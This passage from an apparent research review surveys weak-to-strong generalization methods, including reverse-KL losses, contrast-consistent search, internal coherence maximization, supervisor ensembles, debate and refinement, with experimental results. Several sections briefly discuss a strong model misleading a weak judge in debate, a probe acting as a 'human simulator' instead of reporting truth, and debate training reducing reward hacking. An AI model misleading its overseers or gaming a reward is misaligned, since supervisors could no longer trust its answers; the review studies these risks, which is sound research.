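EleutherAI calls the 16 wins out of 21 weak evidence of a small benefit. Coin tosses would produce at least that many wins only about 1 percent of the time, but tests that accounted for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the five losses must therefore have been large compared with the typical gain.

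This result is consistent with the large gains with GPT-4. EleutherAI roughly estimates, based on compute, that its two models fall in a range where the confidence loss made little difference in the original experiments. A student with eight billion parameters may not be far enough ahead of its supervisor for its own confident answers to be much more reliable than the supervisor's labels.

As another explanation, EleutherAI suggests that direct training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That could be true of familiar language benchmarks, but it was not true of the chat-preference task in the 2026 automated search. There, AI agents using models of similar size raised PGR far above the level reached by direct training, partly with methods based on consistency.

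### Reversing the divergence

The confidence loss adds a second source of labels. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the supervisor's probabilities as the only source but measures the student's distance from them differently.

Ordinary training minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each answer by the supervisor's probability for it. The student therefore incurs a large penalty for ruling out any answer to which the supervisor gives some probability. Reverse KL uses the student's own probabilities as the weights. It penalises the student for favouring an answer that the supervisor gives a low probability, but penalises it little for dropping one that the supervisor gives a moderate probability. If the student can't match every probability, forward KL makes it spread probability across the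 supervisor's options, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one.

Forward KL makes sense when a strong teacher trains a small student. If a strong image classifier is shown a cat and gives "tiger" a higher probability than "dog", the difference contains useful information about how the animals look. A weak supervisor's second and third choices are more likely to be noise, so Yao, Yang and colleagues argue that the student shouldn't have to reproduce them.

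On a yes-or-no question, forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the student's probability equals the supervisor's, but they pull the student towards that value with different strength. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the supervisor is unsure, at 0.5. The pull on the student's underlying score, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, is 0.49 with forward KL and about 0.045 with reverse KL. With reverse KL, an unsure supervisor therefore pulls a confident student much less, whether the student is right or wrong.

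A related loss, reverse cross-entropy, goes further. It is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's preferred answer, however slight the preference. The supervisor's confidence affects only how strongly the loss pushes the student toward that answer. The push is zero for a label of 0.5 and about 15 times as strong for 0.95 as for 0.55, so the effect is similar to giving doubtful labels less weight.

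Yao, Yang and colleagues compared these losses on reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness, with 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons for each. They used six pairs of GPT-2 models and six pairs of Pythia models, all with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged three runs of each experiment. With GPT-2, students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with forward KL in all 12 cases, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. With Pythia, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 cases, about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest that Pythia supervisors are more capable, so their labels contain less noise for the reverse losses to suppress.

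With α at 0.2, adding a confidence loss based on the student's hardened predictions modestly improved the GPT-2 students on the harmlessness data. The confidence loss consistently worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

Yao, Yang and colleagues independently proved nearly the same guarantee of improvement for reverse KL as Mulgund and Pabbaraju. They also proved that, for both forward and reverse KL, the student's loss can be lower than its supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Training on weak labels reduces that disagreement, so training too thoroughly prevents the student from improving on its supervisor.

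They also warn that reverse KL could amplify a supervisor's biases. A labeller who confidently prefers flattering answers gives the student a clear preference to settle on, and neither reverse loss can distinguish that preference from a correct one.

### Answers that are consistent with each other

If the student already has the relevant knowledge, a developer might be able to find it without using the supervisor's labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method for yes-or-no questions called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

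1. The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no". This removes most of the trace of the word itself.
3. They train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "yes" and *p*₋ for "no", by minimizing (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

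The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers reported whichever reading was more accurate.

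Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 percent. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 80 percent.

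*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss isn't specific to knowledge. A probe can reach a loss of exactly zero by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a city. It sets *p*₊ to 1 and *p*₋ to 0 when the question has the property, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The loss is therefore no lower for truth than for any other such property, and the result depends on which one is easiest for the probe to learn.

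Their experiments confirmed this. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes then learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

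More rules of logic might not solve the problem, because Alice's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps predict what they write. A consistency test could then select a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, as easily as it selects a direct translator.

The rules may not have contributed much to the original results, because principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that only finds the direction of greatest variation between the "yes" and "no" activations, gave similar answers to CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why CCS works only sometimes. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions, which is the word at the end. CCS then tends to find the next most salient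 difference, which may or may not be knowledge.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for more than logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It scores a set as

α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels, each given the others) − (number of contradictions)

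where α, usually 50, is unrelated to the weight in the confidence loss. A contradiction might be two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both marked correct. The contradiction term is necessary because giving every item the same label also makes the labels easy to predict.

The algorithm starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it doesn't get stuck on an early mistake, but the probability of doing so shrinks as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

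The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on different labels. The GSM8K task here is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and Alpaca contains human preferences between two responses. The CCS figures come from probes without fine-tuning.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
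|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to preferences. The model predicted people's choices better after training on its own labels than after training on human labels. Part of the reason may be that each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes among four. What a model has learned about people's general preferences could well predict a majority vote better than one annotator's label does.

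The researchers also tested a task that people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60 percent of the time, while a model trained with ICM was right about 80 percent, almost the same as a model trained on correct labels.

For a test closer to commercial use, they used the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so the result shows that they earned similar scores from that model, which isn't quite the same as serving people equally well.

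*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as versions of one procedure. Each looks for the set of answers that is jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. The pretrained model acts as a prior, an initial estimate of which answers are plausible, and according to the paper, no better prior is available in practice. If so, these methods should work well where the prior is sound, but they have no means of correcting its errors.

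One of the ICM experiments compared ICM's labels with another set that was exactly as accurate but had random mistakes. The model always did substantially better with the ICM labels in its prompt, whereas in the experiments with weak supervisors, random mistakes had been the less harmful kind. This is probably because ICM's mistakes are ones the model already tended to make, so they don't make it less accurate. For the same reason, training on ICM's labels can't correct those mistakes.

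ICM also can't convey a preference that the model has no reason to expect. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. People who supervise a model often want something more specific than what most people would approve of, and they have to supply at least some of the information about what they want.

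### When another concept is more salient

Familiar benchmarks may make these methods look more reliable than they are, because truth is often the most salient difference between the right and wrong answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where truth is not the most salient difference. They tested CCS, PCA and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels the examples in its own prompt. They also tested a probe trained with correct labels on the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

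Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation generally lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a character's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Another experiment used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. A developer who saw only confident, consistent answers could not have told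 that they tracked a different property from the one in the prompt.

The methods also struggled with rare cases. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data in which at least 99 percent of the examples were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons did well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, and only with the 70-billion-parameter model. No other result exceeded 0.75. The cut-off in the confidence loss would also have trouble with rare cases, since it relies on the developer knowing how common each answer is.

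The last test mixed mathematics problems with statements about what governments ought to do. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and noncommittal about the politics, but every method's scores were about as extreme for one as for the other. A student trained to be confident could therefore give a firm answer to a moral question on which people disagree.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test the confidence loss, but they note that it resembles the methods they did test. Unlike purely unsupervised methods, the confidence loss has a warm-up during which the weak labels can indicate the right concept. But suppose that by the end of the warm-up the student has learned to prefer the smoother of two summaries. If the labeller correctly gives a smooth but inaccurate summary a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.8, the target at an α of 0.75 is 0.775, so the correct label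 barely changes the student's prediction.

Combining unsupervised training with labelled easy examples, or averaging many probes, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. EleutherAI concludes from its own mixed results that developers would still have to check what a student had learned against ground truth more reliable than ordinary human labels.

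## Improving the supervision before or during training

Filters and modified losses work with existing labels, but a developer can also try to get better labels, for example by combining several supervisors or helping one supervisor. Some of these methods only remove mistakes from what the supervisor has already provided, while others can add new information about what people want. This information matters most when a supervisor makes the same mistake consistently.

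When several people all pick the more smoothly written of two technical summaries, averaging their labels does not correct that preference. Showing them the sentence that their preferred summary gets wrong may lead them to choose the other one.

### Combining several weak supervisors

Copies of one model trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging them removes few errors. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes the copies different by adapting AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains a series of simple classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. EnsemW2S treats every token of a written answer as a separate example.

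1. The researchers give every token in the correct answers the same weight. They also measure ε₀, the share of these tokens that the weak model predicts wrongly before fine-tuning.
2. They draw a sample of tokens in proportion to the weights and train a new copy of the weak model on those tokens only.
3. They measure the copy's weighted error rate, ε, and stop if it isn't below ε₀. Otherwise the copy gets a voting weight of α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ln((1 − ε₀)/ε₀).
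4. They multiply the weight of every token the copy got wrong by e<sup>α</sup>, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2. They train at most five copies.
5. To answer a new question, they multiply each copy's next-token probabilities by its α, add them up, and draw a token from the result. They repeat this until the answer is complete.

Suppose the untuned model gets 40 percent of the tokens wrong and the first copy gets 25 percent wrong. The odds of a correct token rise from 1.5 to 3, so α is ln 2, about 0.69, and each token the copy missed counts twice as much in the next round. The usual multiclass version of AdaBoost compares each classifier with random guessing. With a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, that comparison would give every copy almost the same vote, so the researchers compare each copy with the untuned model instead.

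The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B as the supervisor and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. In the rows marked "hard", the supervisor trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones.

| Test set | One supervisor | Ensemble | Student of one supervisor | Student of ensemble | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| QuaRTz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-MC | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
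| ARC, hard | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| QuaRTz, hard | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Math-MC, hard | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

The ensemble raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on the three ordinary test sets from between 0.28 and 0.51 to between 0.79 and 0.91, using the single supervisor's score as the baseline throughout. This gain came from better labels, since the ensemble was 2.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than one supervisor, while the student's lead over its supervisor was slightly smaller with the ensemble.

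These students also trained on the correct labels that the supervisors had used, which the standard design doesn't allow. Students trained on those correct labels alone scored 56.0, 83.5 and 62.9 on the ordinary test sets. One supervisor's labels therefore added at most 1.5 points, while the ensemble's added 2.1 to 4.6.

EnsemW2S makes fuller use of the ground truth that the developer already has, but it adds no information about what people want, because every copy learns from the same labelled data. This could cause problems if people supplied that data and made mistakes, because the algorithm keeps raising the weight of tokens that earlier copies failed to predict, which would include tokens in wrong human answers. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on factual and mathematical questions and left reward modelling for later work.

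### Supervisors who know different things

Several supervisors with different expertise can provide more information than one, but the training method then has to select whose label to use for each item. Voting fails when only one specialist labels an item correctly and the others outvote it. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) uses the student model to make the selection.

In their main experiment, the supervisors were versions of AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a much stronger vision model. One generalist supervisor covered all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Below it were groups of two, four and eight specialists, and each group divided the categories equally among its members. The student first trained on the generalist's labels. Then, for each image, the researchers picked the specialist whose answer was closest to the student's current answer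 and trained the student on that specialist's label. They repeated this with narrower and narrower specialists.

The specialist's label can still teach the student something. A student may recognise that a picture shows a dog without knowing the breed, which a specialist in dogs can supply. To remove likely errors, the researchers dropped labels that were too far from the student's own predictions, judging this by agreement among the top three categories.

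When an oracle that knew the correct labels chose the specialist, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the supervisors' accuracy by more than five percentage points. Choosing by the student's answers achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. The oracle's figure overstates the specialists' accuracy, though, because picking the right one out of eight already narrows the possible categories from 1,000 to 125. With eight specialists and the error filter, the method beat a single supervisor by more than 15 percent in PGR. On a second dataset, which mixes photographs with sketches and paintings, six specialists gave an improvement of 14 to 17 percent.

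These specialists each learned from part of the same training set, so they added skill but no new labels. Human specialists could add information about what people in their fields consider a good answer. For preferences, however, choosing the supervisor who agrees with the student is risky, because a student that has learned to rate smooth summaries highly would keep choosing labellers who do the same. Liu and Alahi consider it unclear whether their results extend to language or reward models.

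### Debate between strong models

Combining supervisors doesn't help with a question that none of them can answer. The strong model may be able to answer it, but a supervisor who doesn't yet trust the model can't just copy its answer. In a debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to expose.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used debates to train a better supervisor. Qwen-7B was the supervisor, and Qwen-14B provided both the debaters and the student.

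1. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers assign the two answers to debaters A and B at random. A argues for its answer, B argues for the other and lists flaws in A's case, and A replies.
2. They add the transcript to the question and fine-tune Qwen-7B to give the correct answer. They do this four times with a different set of debates each time, which produces four supervisors.
3. The supervisors label the other half of the data. The average of their probabilities becomes the soft label on which the student trains.

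The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets.

| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Direct training | With debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 (0.44) | 92.6 (0.76) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.7 (0.69) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 (0.30) | 88.8 (0.57) | 89.8 |
| Anthropic's preference data | 48.8 | 49.5 (0.35) | 50.2 (0.70) | 50.8 |

The last row is no evidence about preferences. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so even the ceiling model had learned almost nothing.

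On the other three datasets, debate raised the student's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Most of this gain came from combining different debates. A single supervisor with one set of transcripts improved the student by only 0.2 points on each dataset, and four supervisors that shared the same transcripts did at most 0.1 points better than that. Accuracy fell when debates ran longer than three turns, because Qwen-14B had trouble following long transcripts.

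The debaters' arguments could also be poor. In the paper's example, the correct answer is that electromagnets lift heavy loads of scrap iron. Debater B, which has to deny this, argues that they only hold and move magnetic materials. Debater A replies that electromagnets don't hold magnetic materials, which is false as well. A supervisor can learn from many such transcripts which kinds of argument tend to go with right answers, but a person reading only this one would learn little.

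Lang, Huang and Li also tried consultancy, in which one copy of the strong model argues for a randomly chosen answer without an opponent. Having an opponent made very little difference in this setting. Students scored 91.5, 87.8 and 88.3 on the three datasets with consultancy, and 91.7, 88.2 and 88.4 with a single supervisor and one set of debates.

### When debate helps a weak judge

Other experiments have tested whether debate helps a weak model judge answers, but did not train a student on its verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) let the strong model choose which answer to defend. Weak judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the strong model chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly. Debate is therefore most useful as protection against a strong model that is mistaken or misleading.

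*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a similar pattern for code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved judgement in five of eight pairings of debater and judge, mostly by helping judges reject wrong solutions, but it didn't help the weakest pairings. Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit on coding and abstract reasoning problems. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B. Both judges were about as accurate with debate as with consultancy.

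Weaker judges can also gain more from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts remained more reliable during training when it saw an answer and a critique than when it saw the answer alone, and more reliable still when it also saw a reply to the critique. The model trained on those verdicts also became more accurate. With the ordinary judge, adding the reply didn't help further. These results make sense if, to benefit from debate, a judge must be unable to solve the problem alone but able to follow an argument about it.

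Debate on factual questions brings the strong model's knowledge into the labels. Debate on preferences could do more, because a debater might point out the error in the smooth summary to the labeller. Her revised choice would be better evidence of what she wanted, and it would correct her mistake before the student learned it. But a debater might also persuade her of something false, and none of these experiments measured whether people would stand by the choices they made after a debate.

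*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a way to use the strong model's knowledge without a debate. For each item, the strong model writes a short decision tree of relevant considerations, and a weak model that has already learned the desired behaviour picks the ones that decide the label. The researchers report that this worked on six preference datasets. Because the weak model still determines which considerations count, any mistaken values it has would carry over into the labels.

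### Passing labels through intermediate models

A developer can reduce the gap between supervisor and student instead of helping the supervisor. Bootstrapping does this with a chain of progressively larger models, and it gave Burns and colleagues their best results on chess.

*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reviews the results of Burns and colleagues and notes that accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping where it had flattened with direct training. But Burns and colleagues found that bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

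A chain of models receives no information beyond the first supervisor's labels. Any systematic mistake one model learns becomes part of the labels for the next, unless a filter such as a trust function removes it.

### Learning the style and the mistakes of written answers

A written answer contains much more than a yes-or-no label. It can show the student what kind of response people want, but it also exposes the student to every factual error and clumsy step. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) study how to teach the student the kind of response people want without passing on those flaws.

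Their main example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. The researchers told Falcon-7B to answer in this style and asked it who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It replied in fluent pirate talk that it was John Wayne, although GPT-3.5 could give the correct answer, Paul Newman. The supervisor had therefore conveyed the intended style along with a factual error.

In the theory, a pretrained strong model is a mixture of several concepts, such as personas or ways of explaining things. It answers a question *x* using concept *k* with probability *α<sub>k</sub>*. Under that concept, the answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean *β<sub>k</sub>* · *x*, where *β<sub>k</sub>* is a list of coefficients. People want the model to always use one particular concept, *k*\*. A weak supervisor already uses this concept but carries it out badly, by adding random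 noise to its answers or by using the wrong coefficients, which biases the answers.

Fine-tuning the student on biased answers pulls it towards the supervisor, while its original training holds it back. Let *η* be the strength of that resistance, *ε*<sub>w</sub>² the supervisor's squared bias and *ε*<sub>s</sub>² the squared bias of the untuned student, which still mixes all the concepts. The student's expected error is then at least

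(*ε*<sub>w</sub>² + *η*²*ε*<sub>s</sub>²) ÷ (1 + *η*)²

plus a term that is never negative. If the supervisor's squared bias is 0.4, the student's is 0.8 and *η* is 1, the error is at least 0.3, however many weak answers the student trains on. Setting *η* to 0 makes the student copy the supervisor's bias in full, while a very large *η* leaves it as it was. If the supervisor's errors are only random, fine-tuning with *η* at 0 does approach the right answer, but it needs more data than it would with correct answers.

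### Having the strong model rewrite the answers

In this theory, the student already has the concept people want, so the weak answers are needed only to identify it. Somerstep and colleagues therefore use a three-step method called refinement instead of training the student directly on the weak answers.

1. They set aside a few questions with the weak supervisor's answers.
2. They put these examples in front of each remaining question and have the untuned strong model write a new answer.
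3. They fine-tune the strong model on the new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

When its prompt included examples written in pirate style, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in that style and named Paul Newman. It inferred the style from the examples and drew the name from what it had learned in training.

The researchers prove that, with *n* examples in the prompt, the error from choosing the wrong concept is at most proportional to the sum over all the unwanted concepts of

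(*α<sub>k</sub>* ÷ *α<sub>k\*</sub>*) × exp(−*nρ*)

The factor *ρ* depends on the quality of the weak answers. For a biased supervisor, it is *c*²/(36*σ*²), where *σ*² is the ordinary variance of the answers and *c* measures how closely the supervisor's coefficients match the right ones. Suppose there are five equally likely concepts, *σ*² is 0.1 and *c* is 0.8. The sum is then about 0.68 with 10 examples in the prompt and 0.02 with 30. If *c* were only 0.4, it would take 120 examples to reach 0.02.

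The proof assumes that the supervisor's answers don't resemble any of the unwanted concepts. Flawed human answers may break this assumption, because they could fit a concept such as "what a hurried reader would write" better than the intended one. The strong model would then act like the human simulator described earlier, and its rewritten answers would repeat the readers' mistakes more fluently.

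The experiments used four weak models with about two to seven billion parameters as supervisors and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. GPT-4o rated the content and style of each response from 1 to 10. Direct training taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to sound like a pirate but made its answers much less accurate, and accuracy fell further with worse supervisors. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", one directly trained student said in pirate talk that it would list some but gave none.

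The next table compares refinement with two alternatives on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with GPT-4o-mini as the student. Each cell gives the content score, then the style score. One alternative uses GPT-3.5-Turbo as an intermediate model in the training. The other trains on each question twice, once with the weak answer and once with the student's own. This stands in for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't apply without access to the student's weights.

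| Supervisor | Refinement | Intermediate model | Weak and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

The intermediate model passed on both the style and the errors. Mixing in the student's own answers protected the content but weakened the style. Refinement kept most of the content and the style, though on a second set of questions its style scores were well below the intermediate model's for three of the four supervisors.

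On mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved after training on rewritten solutions, while training on the original weak solutions often made it worse. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only when the student beats its own untuned version. By that standard, training directly on the weak solutions failed here, even where the student outperformed its supervisor.

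Refinement cleans up the supervisor's answers, but all the information about what people want comes from the examples in the prompt. Those examples are enough for pirate talk, which a model can recognise from a few sentences and which is unrelated to accuracy. They may not be enough for a preference that people express inconsistently, or one that a handful of examples can't distinguish from a similar preference.

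### Why rewritten answers still contain errors

Somerstep and several of the same colleagues returned to refinement in 2025 with a more general model. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* shows that rewriting leaves an error that more training data can't remove. If *q*(*j*) is the share of answers that should follow concept *j*, and *P*(*k*|*j*) is the chance that the strong model infers concept *k* when the examples came from concept *j*, the share of rewritten answers that follow concept *k* is

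the sum over *j* of *q*(*j*) × *P*(*k*|*j*)

Suppose people always want concept A, and the strong model infers A from the examples 90 percent of the time. One rewritten answer in ten will then follow another concept, whether the developer rewrites a thousand answers or a million. This is consistent with the earlier proof, where the error vanishes as the number of examples in each prompt grows. With a fixed number of examples, some uncertainty about the concept generally remains, and fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce it.

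The researchers also prove that a procedure based on deconvolution, which recovers a signal from a blurred version of it, would reach the right answer with enough data. They describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, but include it to show that methods better than refinement are possible. Any such method needs both the strong model's knowledge and the weak answers. In their test on GSM8K, training on refined answers did worse than training on answers from a more capable model.

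### Weak supervision of reasoning

It is easier to tell which answers to keep in mathematical reasoning, because two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) built an early two-stage method on this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*.

In the first stage, the weak model solves a set of problems, and the strong model solves the same problems with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt. The researchers keep only the problems where the two models' final answers match. They then fine-tune the strong model on the weak solutions, on its own solutions, or on both. Training on both shows the strong model two ways of solving a problem.

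The second stage uses the problems on which the weak model probably went wrong. In one, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model did not double Bob's number and answered 15. The improved student solved the problem in two different ways and got 25 both times. The researchers use the student's confidence to find pairs of solutions like these, then train the student to prefer its own solution to the weak model's.

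With Gemma-2B supervising Llama2-70B on GSM8K, the first stage of the two-stage method beat direct training by 27 points, and the second added 8.5 more. On the hardest MATH problems, the student outperformed a model trained on correct solutions. On OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems, the method beat direct training by 3.2 points with Llama3-8B supervising Llama3-70B.

The method needs no ground truth after the weak model is trained, but it adds no information about what people want. It keeps the answers on which the two models agree, and the strong model supplies much of the improved reasoning. However, the two sets of answers aren't fully independent, because the strong model has seen some of the weak model's solutions. If both models make the same mistake, the first stage will keep the wrong answer, and the second may train the strong model to prefer it.

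### Transferring what a small model learned

Even a carefully selected weak solution is limited by what the weak model can write. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by transferring only the change that training produced in the weak model.

The change comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes solutions and a program rewards those with the right final answer. This is expensive for a large model, because it has to write a great many solutions. The researchers run it on a small model instead and keep a copy from before and after. For any response *y* to a problem, they compute

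*s*(*y*) = ln *P*<sub>after</sub>(*y*) − ln *P*<sub>before</sub>(*y*)

This is positive for responses that the training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The small model's original preferences cancel out. If the training reached the best possible balance between earning rewards and staying close to the original model, *s*(*y*) equals the reward divided by a constant, minus a number that is the same for every response to that problem, so ranking responses by *s* is the same as ranking them by reward.

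The algorithm applies this signal to text that the large student writes itself, which is what "on-policy" means.

1. The student writes up to about 2,000 tokens of a solution.
2. At each position, the researchers take the tokens that the student considers most likely and compute *s* for each of them from the two copies of the small model.
3. They adjust the student to make tokens with a positive *s* more likely and tokens with a negative *s* less likely, in proportion to the probability it already gives them.
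4. A penalty with weight *α* keeps the student close to its original version. After each batch, *α* rises by 1 percent if the average signal was positive and falls by 1 percent if it was negative.

In the ideal case, the student's new probability for a response is proportional to its old probability times (*P*<sub>after</sub>/*P*<sub>before</sub>)<sup>1/*α*</sup>. Suppose the student uses an approach to a problem 40 percent of the time, and training raised the small model's use of it from one half to two-thirds, which doubled the small model's odds of using it. If *α* is 1, the student's odds double too, and it uses the approach 57 percent of the time.

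In the main experiment, training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.5 to 51.3 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and from 24.0 to 37.5 percent on the 2025 one. The table shows how the change affected three student models.

| Student | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
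| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Two of the students were already better than the trained small model and still improved. Training a student to imitate the small model instead passed on that model's limits along with the benefits of its training. When R1-Distill-7B was trained this way, its 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the small model's score.

The transfer also took little compute, adding only about four hours on eight processors. Reinforcement learning took about 320 hours on 32 A100 processors for the seven-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the small one. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, the transfer led to better scores than training the larger model directly.

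The signal becomes unreliable when the student generates text to which both copies of the small model assign very low probability, because the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. This seems to happen more in long solutions. In one comparison, training on 6,000 tokens gave a lower score than training on 2,000, even though it moved the student further towards the small model's change. The best penalty strength also differed between pairs of models.

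Weak models can also help when correct answers are available. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's next-token scores with those of an earlier, weaker version of itself, and trains the combination to predict the correct token. The weaker version still gives some probability to plausible wrong tokens, so training penalizes them more heavily. This raised average mathematics scores by up to 5.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Ground truth remains the training target, and the weak model only affects which errors the training focuses on.

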